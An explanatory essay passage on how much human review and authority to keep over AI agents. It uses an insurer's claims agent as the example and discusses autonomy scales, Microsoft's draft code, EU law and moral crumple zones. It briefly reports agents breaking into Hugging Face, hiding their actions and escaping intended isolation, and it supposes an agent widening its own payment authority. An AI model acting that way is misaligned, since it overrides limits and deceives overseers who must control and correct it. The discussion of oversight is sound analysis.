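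Even an independent reviewer won't catch a mistake in the specification if it only compares the result with the specification. Suppose a company asks for a program that closes a worker's accounts as soon as HR records the worker's departure. The agents build it, every scenario passes, and a model from another company approves it. But HR keeps no records on contractors, so contractors who leave keep their access. A proof in Lean that the program meets its specification would not reveal this gap. A reviewer would have to look beyond the specification, for example by asking who else has an account. A model can ask this too, if someone thinks to tell it to look for missing requirements, but it may need someone at the company to answer.

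Teams can therefore reduce human review of results to the extent that the specification is complete and the check is independent. The tests in METR's study were independent, because people had written them for the original fixes, but they didn't cover everything a maintainer cares about. A team that wrote detailed requirements but let one model build the product, write the tests and judge the results might have a complete specification without an independent check.

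A team can review less than the rule suggests when mistakes do little harm and are easy to undo, as in OpenAI's internal product. More human review also doesn't help much if the reviewers are unreliable. METR's maintainers rejected almost a third of the human-written changes that their projects had already accepted, so one person's verdict is an unreliable standard.

Sometimes nobody can write a complete specification in advance because people learn what they want by looking at a result. Epoch's designer could probably explain what is wrong with a cluttered chart more easily than write rules to prevent every kind of clutter. In these cases, people develop the standard as they review results, and they can turn each judgement into a rule for the next attempt.

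Instead of reading every change, a team can review a random sample. If a careful reviewer finds no faults in 300 randomly chosen changes, the fault rate is probably below 1%, because a 1% rate would produce a sample with no faults only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). That may be enough for a website's layout. But a company that makes 10,000 changes a year to its security software could still have up to 100 faulty ones, and a single fault might let an attacker in. It would need to read every change to the most sensitive parts, such as the code that decides who gets access, and could sample the rest.

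## How much authority should people keep over capable agents?

A company may keep reviewing an agent's work because people still catch its mistakes. That reason disappears if the agent improves until reviewers only make its results worse, but the company may still want reviewers because it believes people ought to make certain decisions, even when an agent would decide better. Tests can measure whether human judgement improves a result, but who should have the authority to decide is partly a question of values.

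Suppose an insurer decides 10,000 storm-damage claims a year, and an audit compares its staff with an agent on the same claims. The numbers are invented.

| | Valid claims refused | Invalid claims paid | All errors | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 300 | 500 | 800 | 92% |
| Agent | 450 | 50 | 500 | 95% |

The agent is more accurate than the insurer's staff, making 450 fewer wrong payments, but it refuses 150 more valid claims. The staff do better if the insurer considers a wrong refusal more than three times as bad as a wrong payment. The audit can measure both kinds of error, but the insurer has to decide how much each one matters. The error counts also depend on how someone reads the policy, such as whether "storm damage" includes a cellar that floods because of a blocked drain.

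If the insurer adjusts the agent until it makes fewer errors of both kinds than the staff do, should people still make the final decisions?

### Keeping people in charge on principle

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) at the AI platform Hugging Face grade agents by how much the model controls. At the lowest of five levels, the model only produces text. At the next three, it chooses between paths in a program, selects tools, and decides whether to continue. At the highest, it writes and runs new code. The researchers compare the benefits and risks at these levels for 14 values, including safety, privacy and efficiency. Some benefits grow with autonomy, since an agent that needs less guidance can help with more tasks. But risks to safety, privacy and security grow too, because the agent can create processes that people didn't foresee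 and their safeguards don't cover.

Mitchell and colleagues find "no clear benefit" in full autonomy and prefer agents over which people keep some control. They cite a 1980 incident in which computers falsely indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and recognised the error.

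The paper's analysis draws on research, product descriptions and news reports, so it supports the claim that risk rises with autonomy but not an estimate of how much. The scale's top level, full autonomy, is also hard to apply. Claude Code and Codex write and run code, which would place them at that level. However, the paper's definition adds that the code must go "beyond predefined constraints", and a sandbox is such a constraint. An insurer's agent that writes a script to compare repair bills would therefore be acceptable only if it cannot escape its sandbox.

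Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026, relies less on people being the better judges. Microsoft predicts in the draft that superintelligent systems will surpass people at most tasks within a decade, according to MediaPost's *Microsoft Releases AI Code Of Conduct Draft* (2026). The draft still puts people in charge because "People matter more than AI", as quoted in BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026). Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* describes the company's aim as very advanced AI "within limits" rather than an entity with "high degrees of autonomy".

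Hennis (2026), in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second*, describes what this would mean for an agent. It must never resist interruption, correction or shutdown, or hide its actions from human auditors. Its autonomous work has an agreed stopping point, after which it needs new authorisation. Text from web pages, files or other AI systems carries no authority by default, so an instruction hidden in a customer's repair bill should have no effect. The agent must also fail at its task if success would "meaningfully violate" the code. For example, if it could settle a claim on time only by bypassing a block on a customer's private records, it would have to miss the deadline.

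The word "meaningfully" leaves some judgement to the model, which has to recognise a violation before it can stop. The draft also gives Microsoft's code priority over the policies of the company that deploys the model, and gives those policies priority over users' preferences. The insurer could restrict its agent further but could not remove Microsoft's rules, and a customer would have less say than either company.

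The draft covers Microsoft's own MAI models but not the other models the company hosts. Microsoft was not yet using the draft in training when the six-week consultation opened. It plans for a revised version to guide development from 2027. Hennis recommends that buyers treat the draft as evidence of what the company intends, not as a working control.

### Keeping authority over goals and limits

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect people to keep control without making every decision. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and other technologies that spread over decades. As machines took over physical labour, more people worked at operating and supervising them. The two predict that a growing share of human work will similarly consist of specifying tasks for AI and controlling it. Their forms of control include audits, monitoring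 and methods from other fields of engineering, such as automatic cut-offs and giving each component only the access it needs. None of these requires a person who can do the task better than the AI.

McAteer, who objects to models absorbing their own permissions, draws a similar division. He also wants to keep three other things outside the model: identity, trust and people's ability to follow what an agent does. He thinks the scaffold will become how the agent reaches people, whose attention is scarce. He predicts that by August 2027 every company building agents will offer settings for when an agent may interrupt, which decisions it may make alone and which need approval.

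McAteer also wants these settings to learn from people's corrections, which partly undermines his argument. If the insurer's agent learns from a hundred approvals that it may pay claims of up to £5,000 without asking, it has widened its own authority. It could instead propose a higher limit and leave the decision to a manager.

*Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, a report from the United Nations University, treats the scaffold as something regulators can govern in its own right. It recommends that institutions document which tools an agent has, which actions need approval, how long they keep records and how they could replace the model. Formal authority over an agent is of little use without this information. The report also warns that institutions with few engineers may depend on hosted agents that they can't inspect, modify or replace.

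Limits on agents also have to hold. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face and at times tried to hide what they had done, according to BNN Bloomberg. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, called the incident "a warning shot". METR investigated and found that the agents belonged to a larger group whose members OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another. People had chosen the limits, but they had little authority over what the agents did once those limits failed.

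### Withdrawing people where agents do better

Mechanize, a company that builds training environments for AI, aims to automate the entire economy. In *The future of AI is already written* (2025), its founders argue that technologies tend to arrive once the earlier steps are in place, whatever any one society prefers. They expect AI that fully replaces workers to outcompete AI that only assists them. In their view, the only remaining choice is whether to speed up this change or wait for others to bring it about. They welcome it because they expect enormous gains in living standards.

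Mechanize's argument is about labour and does not directly address who should have authority over a disputed decision. A prediction that insurers will replace their staff doesn't establish that they should do so.

*Comparative Efficiency of Informal and Formal Prediction Procedures* (1996), by the psychologists William Grove and Paul Meehl, reviewed 136 studies that compared experts' judgement with mechanical methods, such as a formula that predicts how a patient will respond to treatment. The mechanical methods almost always did at least as well. Grove and Meehl concluded that it is unethical to use the less accurate method for important decisions about people.

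This argument is strong in the insurance example. If the agent makes fewer errors of both kinds, keeping staff in charge means more families wait in damaged houses for money the insurer owes them. Anyone who wants staff to decide the claims has to explain what those families gain in return.

### Who sets the rule, hears the appeal and pays?

None of these writers discusses storm claims. Applied to the insurer, their arguments suggest roughly these answers:

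| | People in charge on principle | People set goals and limits | The better decider decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary claims | Agent, if people can stop and correct it | Agent, within limits that people audit | Agent |
| Setting the rule | People | People | People choose the aim, and the agent finds the best rule |
| Hearing an appeal | A person who can overturn the decision | A person who can also have the rule reviewed | Whoever is most accurate, perhaps another agent |
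| Paying for an error | Insurer | Insurer | Insurer |

The positions in the first two columns differ less than their slogans do. Mitchell and colleagues accept agents with partial autonomy, and Microsoft's code allows autonomous work, so neither would require an employee to decide every claim. They differ from Narayanan and Kapoor mainly in how firmly they rule out giving up control later.

The clearest conflict is over which rules the agent should use. An agent that reviews insurance claims might discover that those submitted after midnight are more often dishonest, and become more accurate by treating them with suspicion. An insurer that cares only about accuracy would keep this rule. A manager might reject it as unfair to honest customers who work late shifts, and more data on midnight claims wouldn't settle the disagreement.

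A customer may appeal with new evidence, such as a photograph of the roof before the storm. The agent could consider that as well as a person could, or better. A customer may also appeal because the midnight rule seems unfair, even if the agent applied it correctly. Only someone with authority over the rule can act on that complaint.

Payment is the easiest part to settle, because an agent has no money of its own. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay Jake Moffatt, who had relied on wrong information about bereavement fares from the airline's chatbot. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. An insurer might recover some of its losses from the agent's supplier, depending on their contract, but the customer shouldn't have to wait for the outcome.

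### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act (2024) requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. They must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. Article 26 requires companies using these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

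Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each decision. A human on the loop can be enough, if that person can really understand the system and stop it. The required oversight depends on the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting where people use it.

Under the original Act, these duties would have applied to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, and in May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the date to 2 December 2027.

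The storm-damage agent may not fall under Article 14, because the insurance uses listed in Annex III are risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, not decisions on property claims. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, is more relevant and has applied since 2018. Its Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on individuals. If the insurer relies on its contract with the customer or the customer's consent to make such decisions, the customer has a right to human intervention and can contest the result. Article 22 may still apply if an employee approves every decision without reading it. In 2023 the EU's highest court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score.

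Article 14 is harder to apply when many agents share the work. Suppose an insurer handles claims with four agents from three companies. The first reads the claim, the second estimates the repair costs, the third looks for fraud and the fourth decides. Each agent might have its own stop button, but stopping the fourth would not cancel payments it has already passed to the bank. An overseer might understand each agent separately and still fail to notice that the second misreads the first one's reports. Oversight has to cover the combined system, and the insurer may be the only party that knows how the agents work together. If an insurer turns a general-purpose system into a high-risk one, Article 25 can make the insurer its legal provider, with the duty to build in oversight.

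The law gives little guidance on how to do this. Under a useful rule in Microsoft's draft, any sub-agent must work under at least the same safety limits as the agent that delegates to it and must obey shutdown instructions (Gibson (2026), in *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*). UNU explains that such a rule is necessary because delegation can give a sub-agent access that the first agent never had. UNU's report also warns that compaction can make the record of a session hard to audit. The four insurance agents would need one switch that stops them all and holds pending payments, and one complete log of what they sent each other.

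### Blame without control

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish describes a danger of nominal oversight. The nearest human operator can take the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it, and this protects the system's reputation. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew lost control. Many accounts emphasised the pilots' errors. Elish argues that the automation also contributed, because it left pilots with little practice at flying by hand and then returned control to them in a confusing emergency.

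At the insurer, an employee might have to confirm 300 of the agent's decisions in an eight-hour day, or one every 96 seconds. When the agent wrongly refuses a claim, the log shows she approved the refusal. But she didn't choose the rule or the daily target, and reading each file properly would take far longer than 96 seconds. Even people who aren't tired often miss dangerous actions in approval prompts, so her employer could have predicted that she would miss some errors.

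She should answer for what she could reasonably have known and changed. Ignoring a customer's photograph would be her mistake, but if nobody had time to look at photographs, whoever set the target is at fault. Removing her from the process would end the unfair blame but could leave nobody feeling responsible, so the insurer would need to name someone with the power to suspend the agent, change its rules and pay customers back.

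Companies can face a milder version of the same problem. Hennis notes that Microsoft's draft makes the companies that deploy its models responsible for using them appropriately, although Microsoft's rules rank above theirs. An insurer could therefore be held responsible for a model's refusal to act, even if it couldn't override that refusal. Unlike the employee, the insurer can test the model beforehand, negotiate the contract or choose another supplier.

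### What evidence could change their minds?

Mitchell and colleagues base much of their case against fully autonomous agents on risk, so a good safety record should weaken that case. To do so, the record would have to show that these agents provide benefits more limited agents could not, without causing more harm, over a period long enough to include rare disasters. The paper does not specify how long that period would be or how much harm is acceptable.

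In its draft, Microsoft already expects agents to make better decisions, so evidence that they do would not refute its position. But Microsoft also bases its ranking of people over AI on the claim that its models are "not conscious" and have no welfare to consider. Anthropic's constitution for Claude calls such questions "deeply uncertain". If models turned out to have interests, Microsoft would need a further argument for giving those interests no weight.

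Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would spread through the economy over decades, and that it would not do much better than trained people at forecasting political events or persuading people to act against their own interests. Agents have taken over coding at AI companies much faster than that timescale suggests, although other industries may follow more slowly. Repeated failures of well-designed limits would be a more direct problem for their approach, because control over goals and limits is not enough if people can't keep an agent within the limits they set.

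The case for withdrawing people would be weaker if they improved on the agent's decisions in situations that can be identified. In Meehl's example, a formula may correctly predict that a professor usually goes to the cinema on a certain evening, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore it. If the insurer's staff could reliably spot such cases, they should be allowed to override the agent when one arises. If they also overrode it in hundreds of ordinary cases, the errors they added could outweigh the ones they prevented.

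Average accuracy can also hide the risk of one large failure. An agent that misreads a new clause may repeat the same error in 2,000 claims after a single storm, whereas a hundred employees may misread it in different ways. An insurer could test for this with unusual claims and simulated disasters. Mechanize's prediction can be tested too. It would be less convincing if firms could profitably replace all their staff but chose not to for many years.

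People who agreed on all these facts would still have some disagreements about values. Suppose that giving people the final say causes 40 extra wrong decisions a year. An audit can establish that number, but not whether the insurer's customers should accept it in return for human control. The number can be much lower if people keep authority over the rules and appeals but leave ordinary claims to the agent. It will rarely be zero, because real authority includes being allowed to overrule the agent, and people will sometimes do so wrongly.

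The term "human control" also does not specify which people have control. The model's maker, the insurer's managers, a regulator and the customers may all want different rules, and the customers suffer most from a wrong refusal. Customers may also disagree with each other. One might want to explain her flooded cellar to a person, even if she knows that the agent is right more often, while another might want the decision most likely to be correct.
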